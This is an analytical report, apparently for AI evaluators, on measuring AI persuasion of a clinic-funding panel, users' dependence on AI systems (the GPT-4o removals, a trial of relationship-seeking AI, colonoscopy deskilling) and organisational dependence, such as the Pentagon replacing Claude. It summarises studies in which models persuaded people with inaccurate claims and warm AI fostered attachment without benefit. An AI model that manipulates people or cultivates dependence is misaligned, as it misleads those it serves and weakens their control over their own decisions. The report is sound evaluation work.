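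The 2025 experiment in *Science* had found a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than this second group, as were models told to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

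Some other factors mattered less than many people had feared. Tailoring the argument to the participant's views or background added 0.4 points on average, and using ten times as much computation in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, and sent that reply at each turn. This raised the effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Evaluators therefore can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its size, and their results may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

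Greater persuasiveness also tended to come with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the source of the persuasion, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. In the comparison with human experts, participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of such claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

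These are mostly correlations, and conversations with more claims may differ in other ways. Costello and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by removing one component at a time. Their standard AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points in the first of their two studies, while an AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by 3.8.

A version instructed to keep its messages short used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, yet did no worse, at 13.8 points. Density may still matter, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six points or more. In the study with the debaters, cutting the AI's claims by two thirds reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If the effect depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, losing a third of them should reduce it by about 1.5 points, which Costello and colleagues would probably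 have missed. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that an AI needs some facts to persuade but gains less from each additional one.

In another of their variants, which matters more for the clinic panel, an AI told to inform people rather than persuade them lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. It still presented facts and counterarguments against the theory. So a health authority that only asked its assistant to inform the panel can't rule out a persuasive effect, because the selection of facts may be enough to persuade people.

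The panel's assistant writes one-page briefs, which probably persuade less than conversations do. In the 2025 experiment, a conversation with the model GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, while a 200-word message from it moved them by about 6.9. Costello and colleagues found that a single tailored message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its studies were smaller. An evaluator could reasonably reduce the conversational figures by a fifth to a third for an assistant that only writes briefs.

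### From seven minds to one vote

A shift of 13 points sounds modest, but it can have a larger effect on a majority vote. Suppose each of the seven panel members would vote for a clinic with probability 0.45, and that talking with the assistant raises this to 0.58. If p is the probability that a member votes yes, the probability of at least four yes votes is

P = Σ C(7, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7,

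where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of seven. P is 39 percent when p is 0.45 and 67 percent when p is 0.58. The clinic's chance of an award thus rises by 28 points, more than twice the shift in each member.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | Chance of a majority before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent votes, each up 13 points | 39% | 67% |
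| All seven always vote the same way | 45% | 58% |
| Only one member talks with the assistant | 39% | 43% |
| Vote held months later, each up 1.9 points | 39% | 43% |
| Each member starts at 10% instead of 45% | 0.3% | 5% |

Real members do not vote independently. They read the same brief, so an argument that convinces one will often convince others, and they talk before voting. Discussion could spread the assistant's arguments to members who skipped the brief, or let one well-informed sceptic rebut them. The calculation also applies only to close decisions, because a clinic that almost nobody wants will still almost certainly lose.

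A harder problem is that the experiments measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, not the probability of voting yes. Suppose members vote yes whenever their agreement is above 50. Moving all seven from 45 to 58 then turns unanimous rejection into unanimous approval, while moving them all from 20 to 33 leaves the result unchanged.

Costello and colleagues' results give some idea of how the scale relates to changing sides. In their first study, the average belief fell by 10.9 points, and 16.5 percent of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it. In the second, the figures were 14.6 points and 23.1 percent. In both, the share who changed sides was larger than the average shift, even though participants had started at around 80. Reading 13 points as a change of 13 percentage points in the vote may therefore be about right or even cautious, at least for people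 with similar starting views.

The petition studies give more reason for doubt, because attitudes and signatures responded to different things. Instructions to use information about the issue worked well on attitudes but gained the fewest signatures of eight strategies, at 16.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. They suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are separate processes. A panel member has to vote, so the assistant doesn't need to mobilise anyone, and a vote is probably closer to an attitude than a signature is, but only an experiment on votes could confirm that guess.

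*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) comes closer to the panel's situation. In the study, 407 people decided whether to approve a public budget for a fictional city that faces flooding, after reading an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. They then talked with an assistant that presented counterarguments but was instructed not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. With all four versions of the assistant, most of the people who had approved the budget rejected it afterwards.

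Again, opinions and decisions responded differently. A neutral assistant that did not refer to the participant's background lowered confidence in the experts more than one that was only warm or only personalised, but the researchers could not detect any difference in how many people changed their decision. It is hard to attribute the reversals to persuasion because every participant used an assistant that argued against the experts and encouraged them to think again. There was no control group to show how many would have changed their decision anyway.

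### Would officials be harder to persuade?

The experiments measure what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade. Whether it would manipulate people without such an instruction is a separate matter. In the other direction, most of the experiments involve a single short conversation, and Gausen notes that influence can build up with repeated exposure. (A month-long trial at the AI Security Institute studied this for AI that seeks a relationship with its users.)

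The participants were also strangers to their persuader, were paid for their attention, and had little at stake. In the comparison with human experts, their most consequential choice was what to do with £1. An official deciding whether to close a maternity clinic has more reason to check what they are told, because they may have to explain a wrong decision to patients and a minister.

Rival persuaders were also mostly absent. Participants heard from a single human or AI on each issue, whereas a panel member hears from clinics, civil servants and six colleagues. If an equally persuasive opponent replied to each of the assistant's arguments, much of the effect might cancel out. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment did hear another side from the experts, but the experts could not reply to the assistant.

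It also matters what people know about the system's purpose. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone had already noticed that it was one. A notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, cut the shift from about 13 points to 6.3. But Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss when they told participants the AI would try to change their minds, and they estimated a probability of at least 97 percent that at least half of the effect remained. The evidence is mixed on how well officials would resist a chatbot if they knew a lobbyist ran it, and they have no such warning about an assistant their own authority has appointed to inform them.

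None of these experiments recruited officials to make decisions in their own field, so the evidence on expertise is indirect. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, people who already know the facts should change their minds less. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This is consistent with that prediction, though the figures measure the AI's lead over humans rather than its full effect.

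AI can persuade even people who hold strong views or distrust it. Costello and colleagues found that talking to an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories, including among the most convinced believers. It worked about as well on people who had already heard many arguments against their theory. Across three pooled experiments, the effect among people with low trust in AI was still 10.7 points.

An AI system probably changes officials' views less on questions they know well, such as whether rural areas need more clinics. The effect may not be much smaller when they judge individual applications, because a doctor on the panel may know a great deal about maternity care but know only what the brief says about a particular clinic's finances.

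The health authority could test this on its own panel with old or invented applications. For each application, about half the members, chosen at random, would read a brief that favours the clinic, and the rest would read a neutral brief with the same basic facts. Every member would then rate the application from 0 to 100. Forty applications and seven members give 280 ratings, which is enough to detect a shift of about eight points if the ratings vary about as much as the final ratings in Costello and colleagues' first study and differences between members don't add much noise.

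## Measuring how much individual users depend on a system

A person's dependence on a system is how much they would lose if it were withdrawn, given their alternatives. Persuasion experiments can't detect this, because a member of the clinic panel could find the assistant's arguments unconvincing and still need its briefs.

### Why hours of use and trust are weak measures

In Emerson's account, people depend less on a system when alternatives are easy to reach. Hours of use are easy to count, but they don't show what alternatives a person has. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may be able to switch to a rival product in a minute, and so may depend on it much less than someone who uses a system once a month for a task that nobody in the office can still do by hand.

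Self-reported trust measures whether people believe a system is reliable, not how much they depend on it. People can trust a system they could easily do without, or depend on one they distrust. Asking them how much they would miss a system measures dependence more directly, but they may have to guess because they have never had to go without it.

The direct method is a withdrawal test: remove the system, by plan or by accident, and record what people lose, who objects and how long replacement takes. People can lose three things:

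- Emotional loss is the sadness or grief people feel when the system is gone. It can occur even if the replacement does every task equally well.
- Practical loss is the work that takes longer, comes out worse or doesn't get done until the person finds a replacement.
- Loss of skill means that the person now does worse without the system than before they first used it.

To separate lost skill from lost help, an evaluator needs a measurement from before the system arrived. Let B be a person's performance before they had the system, W their performance with it, and A their performance after its removal. Then

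W − A = (W − B) + (B − A).

The first bracket is the help the person no longer gets, and the second is the skill they have lost. Suppose a panel member used to catch 60 percent of the budget errors in applications, catches 80 percent with the assistant, and catches 50 percent after it is removed. Her rate falls by 30 points when the assistant is removed, 20 because she no longer has its help and 10 because her own skill has declined. An evaluator who started measuring after the assistant was introduced could observe only the 30-point total.

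### The two removals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran a very large withdrawal test when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users' accounts. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users had lost a way of working and others felt bereft. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes described how GPT-4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression. Within three days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back, and it returned as an option for paying users.

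OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time permanently. When it announced the retirement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o give some idea of what users felt they had lost. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post, with high agreement. About 13 percent of the posts described practical dependence, such as a creative business that relied on the model, and about 27 percent described emotional attachment. The 6 percent that described both are counted in each figure. Most posts (59 percent) fitted none of the study's ten categories.

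Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them using Wu's codebook. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its replies, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised support or a history of working together. (A post could count under two reasons.)

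Of the posts clear enough to classify, 2.3 percent were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Users may have seen no substitute, or those who found one may have stopped posting under the hashtag.

The two studies are better evidence of what kinds of loss people felt than of how common each kind was. People who post under a protest hashtag are those who object, and they write for an audience. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Results also vary with language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of 74 Japanese posts from the first two days, but in only 38 percent of 76 English ones.

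The removal was also a messy test of dependence, because users lost GPT-4o, got a replacement that many of them disliked, and had no say, all on the same day. Lai found that 52 percent of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" made demands about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts, but only 31 posts used such words. Some of the anger was probably about the lack of choice, which people can resent without depending on the model.

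### How much leverage did GPT-4o have?

Within days of removing GPT-4o, OpenAI reversed its decision under pressure from users. GPT-4o had no money and no authority over OpenAI's plans, and many of the people protesting could no longer talk to it. But users depended on the model, and OpenAI depended on its users, many of whom paid a subscription. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o tried to bring about the reversal, though its conversations had made people want to keep it.

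Attachment was only one cause of the reversal. Users also complained about broken workflows and about a new system that chose a model for them, sometimes apparently a cheaper one. OpenAI responded to these complaints too, by raising usage limits and promising to display which model was answering. In his explanation, Altman mentioned both people's attachment to particular models and their workflows. Bringing back an existing model probably cost OpenAI little, so the episode is weak evidence about what users could have obtained if their demands had been expensive to meet.

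The concession lasted about six months. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August, yet OpenAI retired the model anyway. The number of protesters is therefore a poor measure of leverage, which depends on what the company stands to lose. By February most users had moved to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI said it had used users' feedback to improve the personality of its newer models and add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This fits Emerson's theory, since many users now had an acceptable alternative.

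The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how many people still depended on GPT-4o. It appears to be a share of all users, including those on free accounts who couldn't select the model, and it could still represent several hundred thousand people. Since September 2025, OpenAI had also been able to switch sensitive conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice. The remaining users may also have been unusually dependent, since those who could easily leave had six months to do so.

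If OpenAI is right that the protest shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, some of GPT-4o's influence outlasted it. This matters for safety because people may become attached to features that a developer wants to remove. Wu notes that OpenAI had described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Naito argues that attachment makes such changes politically or commercially difficult, and that developers should therefore measure attachment before it becomes widespread.

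### A month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI

Posts about GPT-4o can't show whether a model's behaviour causes attachment, because people chose how to use it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

Researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's style when added to its internal activations. The warm versions showed emotion, talked about themselves and signalled an interest in the relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed emotional and personal topics, and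 the rest debated UK politics. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. On a scale from 0 to 100, people initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen.

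Participants' desire to talk with the AI did not fall. Each week, they rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they were that their conversations had finished for the week. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. People who had talked with a relationship-seeking version also rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher.

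Neither hours of use nor helpfulness ratings would have revealed these differences, because everyone had the same schedule and the ratings were almost identical for warm and cold versions. The month of conversations with warm versions also brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health compared with cold ones, so people can apparently become attached to a system without measurably benefiting from it.

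Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, at a steering strength of 0.5, and was lower at the warmer setting of 1.0. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from various developers on the same scale, and the median for those released in 2025 was 0.28.

The trial ended with a small withdrawal test. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. In the main trial, 44 percent said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who finished at once. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 percent still did so, and some of the goodbyes in the main trial were therefore probably politeness. The choice also didn't differ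 significantly between warm and cold versions overall, so it is at best a rough measure of attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23 percent of participants, liking fell over the month while separation distress rose. They consider this pattern a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one additional person would show it for every 23 who talked with a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with the relationship-seeking version to people who debated politics with the relationship-avoiding one. But the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny decline in liking counts as much as a steep one.

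Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. So the trial measured sadness about an approaching loss, but not how long the sadness lasted or what people turned to instead.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

People can lose a skill without noticing, as long as the system keeps working. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

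The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of the 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

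There are several other possible explanations:

- The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might account for the result.
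- The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.
- Patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.
- The before and after periods fell in different seasons, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI.

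The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, so anyone who began measuring after the AI arrived would have concluded that it raised detection by 2.9 points. But the doctors had achieved 28.4 percent before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already lost some skill. However, a change in patients or a heavier workload would also lower both rates, and the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment.

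*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, is the closest thing to a replication. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

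| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve after the AI was removed, but this gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each procedure. The three who did the fewest procedures in the last phase had started with the lowest detection rates, so the group's average rose when they did fewer.

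Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Their result is also imprecise, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

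The Polish study is a good reason to test for lost skill, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is or that AI caused it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American (*Is AI ruining our skills?*) that the effect needs more research.

Other evidence is consistent with the Polish study. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The magazine also reports a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others 67 percent. The engineers who used AI had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one, so comparing them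 with their own earlier performance would not reveal the effect. To detect it, an evaluator needs a comparison group that learns without the system.

### Designing a planned withdrawal test

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works under both conditions in a random order. The health authority could run something similar with its panel:

1. Before the assistant arrives, each member assesses a set of old applications with known errors.
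2. After some months of use, the authority withdraws the assistant from each member for several rounds, starting on a randomly chosen date. Busy periods and unusual batches of applications then affect members with and without the assistant about equally.
3. Members without it may use any alternative they would really have, such as a colleague or another AI model. Banning alternatives would exaggerate their dependence.
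4. The evaluator records hours worked, errors missed and how members feel, and lets them get the assistant back early in exchange for some tedious paperwork. Like the goodbye in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this gives attachment a cost.
5. The withdrawal continues until performance stops changing, so that the evaluator can see whether lost skill returns.

The main practical difficulty is sample size. An evaluator needs about 1,400 judgements in each phase to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 65 percent in the share of applications judged correctly. Seven members who each judge forty applications a round would need five rounds per phase, and more if some members are much better than others. With one panel, the evaluator can therefore detect only large losses quickly, so the authority might do better to pool results from several panels.

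The evaluator also has to decide how much warning to give before withdrawing the system. With notice, people can prepare, as GPT-4o's users could in February 2026 but not in August 2025. Notice therefore makes the test more like an orderly retirement than a sudden outage. Participants can agree to a withdrawal on an unknown date, which keeps some of the surprise without deceiving them.

These tests are hardest to run ethically on the people who depend most on a system. Some #keep4o posts described GPT-4o as a lifeline during depression, and deliberately taking a companion away from someone in that position could seriously harm them. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, gave participants a button to stop a conversation and alert the researchers, and offered support materials at the end. Even with these safeguards, an evaluator should probably exclude people in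 crisis and learn about them from accidental outages or voluntary, gradual reductions in use. Excluding them means the planned tests will underestimate the most severe dependence.

Testing users without the assistant can also harm other people. In Poland, colonoscopy without AI was already part of normal care, so patients still received a standard treatment on the days without it. But on the clinic panel, a member who struggles without the assistant might reject a clinic that deserves funding. The test should therefore use old applications, or have someone check the decisions before they take effect.

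Requiring consent also biases the results, because people who know they can't manage without a system are more likely to refuse to give it up. An evaluator can record how many people refuse and ask them why.

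## Measuring how hard a system is for an organisation to replace

An organisation can depend on a system even if none of its staff do. Each member of the clinic panel might be able to judge an application unaided, but the health authority still couldn't award grants on time if nobody had three weeks to read all forty applications. Conversely, the members might struggle without the assistant even though the authority has a replacement ready to use on Monday. An evaluator therefore has to measure the organisation's dependence separately from that of its staff.

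### What to record

Five quantities cover most of it:

- The tasks that stop without the system. On the panel, the briefs and the ranking would stop, but the members could still vote.
- The time until a substitute works, counted from the day the system goes to the day something else does its tasks to an agreed standard. A signed contract with a new supplier is not yet a working substitute.
- The one-off cost of switching, which includes buying the substitute, rebuilding whatever connects to it, checking its output and retraining staff.
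- The number of tested alternatives, meaning those that have recently done the organisation's real work to the agreed standard.
- The number of staff who can still do the work by hand. If the authority's two grant analysts have left, this may be zero.

Suppose losing the assistant costs the health authority £40,000 a month in temporary staff and late awards. If it takes seven months to get a substitute working, the authority's exposure (its total loss until then) is 7 × £40,000 = £280,000, plus the one-off cost of switching. With a tested second supplier, the change takes one month and the exposure is £40,000, even though the panel uses the assistant in the same way.

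The exposure is also a rough measure of power in Emerson's sense, the resistance that one side could overcome. If the supplier threatened to withdraw the assistant unless the authority accepted terms that would cost it £200,000, an authority without a backup would lose less by giving in. With a backup, it would lose less by refusing. (Whether such leverage belongs to the assistant or to its maker is a separate question.)

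If there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing the assistant, a tested second supplier saves the authority an average of £24,000 a year, a tenth of the £240,000 difference. The authority should be willing to spend up to that much a year to keep the second supplier ready.

An organisation usually replaces a system one task at a time, and some tasks matter more than others, so progress reports that count tasks can be misleading. Say the missing briefs account for £10,000 of the monthly loss and the missing ranking for £30,000. If the authority replaces the briefs after one month and the ranking after seven, its exposure is still £220,000, even though it replaced half of the tasks within a month.

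### Why spending and usage figures don't show dependence

The best-documented case of an organisation replacing an AI system is the US Department of Defense's removal of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2026. The value of the department's contracts was a poor guide to how hard this would be. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but Claude was the only one of their models on its classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). A defence official told the magazine that one key reason was that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the military's cloud capacity.

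Usage figures were no better, partly because the department didn't have them. In February it was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products, Defense One reported. According to Mathews (2026), the department used Claude mainly through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. An auditor who looked only for direct purchases from Anthropic would have missed this use. After the ban, the department ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic, so it was still finding out how much it depended on Claude after deciding to remove it.

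Even complete usage figures would not have shown what alternatives an organisation had, just as hours of use don't show what alternatives an individual has. An organisation can also overcount its alternatives if it doesn't know which suppliers its vendors depend on. If the clinic panel's assistant and its backup come from two companies that both build on the same underlying model, the backup does not protect the authority against losing that model.

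### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Military users had six months to stop using Anthropic's products. One court ruled against the ban in August (Deutscher, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026), and another upheld the designation in September by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

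| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation |
| 5 March | The department formally notifies Anthropic |
| Early June | The department is still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements |
| End of August | Deadline for removing Claude |
| 10 September | A senior official estimates that about 90% has moved |
| Late September | Claude is still in use, according to the BBC's sources |
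| 5 October | An official says use has ended |

The removal took seven months from the formal notice, or about a week longer from Hegseth's announcement, and finished roughly five weeks after the deadline. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the removal ran late because several systems contained Claude. The date of the formal notice comes from Fortune (2026), and the June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

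Forecasts of how long replacement would take had varied widely. Before the ban, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might need three months or more to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks, and that replacing the capability could take 12 months or longer. In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). These estimates weren't all of quite the same thing, but an organisation relying on them could have planned for anything from three months to a year and a half.

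Official expectations were also unreliable. A defence official had expected more frontier models, the most capable kind, to be widely available before summer on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini there until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Some work continued more slowly during the change. An official told Reuters in March that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a task they had given to Claude. Developers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and faced losing the agents they had built with Anthropic's products to sift through data. According to Air Force Times, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and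 targeting, because people had used Claude Code to build many of its prompts and workflows.

A substitute can also be available but not very useful. In September, one official with access to GenAI.mil said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official spoke anonymously and wasn't reporting a test, and blamed the portal more than the models because it didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Still, the remark is a good reason to measure replacement time until work returns to its previous standard, which may be long after staff can log in to the substitute.

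### When did Claude leave Maven?

Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about the most important system. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

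The BBC gave a different account, relayed by Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), in which Claude was still in Maven after the end-of-August deadline. Former officials and contractors said the department used Claude until late September for research, gathering and analysing intelligence, and operations against Iran. On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The same day, Ferreira's *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (2026) described this as a complete stop.

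Much of what Michael and the BBC's sources said is compatible. If 10 percent of the work remained on 10 September, Claude would still have been in use later that month. Their accounts conflict over Maven. Michael may have meant that Maven's users had switched to other models for their main work, while the BBC's sources may have known of older workflows that still sent requests to Claude. One side may also be wrong. Michael had an interest in showing that the removal had gone smoothly. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some were contractors who had worked on the department's AI projects. The contractors may have known the systems well, but they had their own interests.

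Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the department had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. His statement doesn't establish when Maven changed over. Sankar is also an interested party, since Palantir supplies Maven. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that he says customers' ability to switch between models is driving Palantir's commercial growth.

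Request logs would resolve the disagreement. For each task, an evaluator needs to know when the old model received its last request and when the new one first met the required standard. The evaluator could also use the logs to check whether Michael's 90 percent was a share of systems, users or requests. The distinction matters because, in the clinic example, the authority could move half its tasks in a month but reduce its exposure by only about a fifth.

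Michael conceded that the department had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", and he thought so regardless of the dispute, because any single model might fall behind its competitors. Sankar said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as some with openly available weights, and that the people who build applications choose among them. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. If that is right, losing any one of these suppliers would now probably disrupt the department much less than losing Anthropic did.

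The department's dependence on AI models as a group may not have fallen. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. He was defending his company's product and gave no breakdown, but even a much smaller saving could make AI hard to replace if the planners moved to other jobs. A second supplier protects the department against a dispute with one company, but would be little help if researchers found the same dangerous flaw in every leading model.

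### Was seven months slow or fast?

The case can be read as showing that an AI model is hard to replace. The department was determined and very well funded, Hegseth had given a direct order, and three rival developers already had contracts, yet it missed its deadline and needed over seven months to remove one model. The case can also be read as showing that even deep reliance, on classified networks and during a war, was reversible within a year.

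Seven months is probably longer than the work required. Staff had six months to switch and little reason to finish early. Some deliberately worked slowly, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. The fighting with Iran also began the day after Hegseth's announcement, a bad time to change software. But the department had close substitutes. An organisation that had none, or couldn't afford to rebuild its software, might take much longer.

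The staff who objected could delay the removal but not prevent it. They had some influence, but less than the users who got GPT-4o back within days.

The case is reassuring for anyone worried that organisations will become permanently unable to remove an AI system. It is less reassuring if a system turns out to be dangerous and has to be removed within a week, because the department had no comparable model ready on its classified networks for the first few months.

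The Pentagon went on using Claude in a war after declaring its maker a risk to national security, although it could have cut off access on the first day and accepted the losses. One expert told Reuters this was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool, and it seems to be the best evidence of dependence in the case. The department had to choose between losing the tool and relying on a supplier it considered a risk, and its choice shows which it was more willing to accept. The forecasts and the officials' later assurances were only statements.

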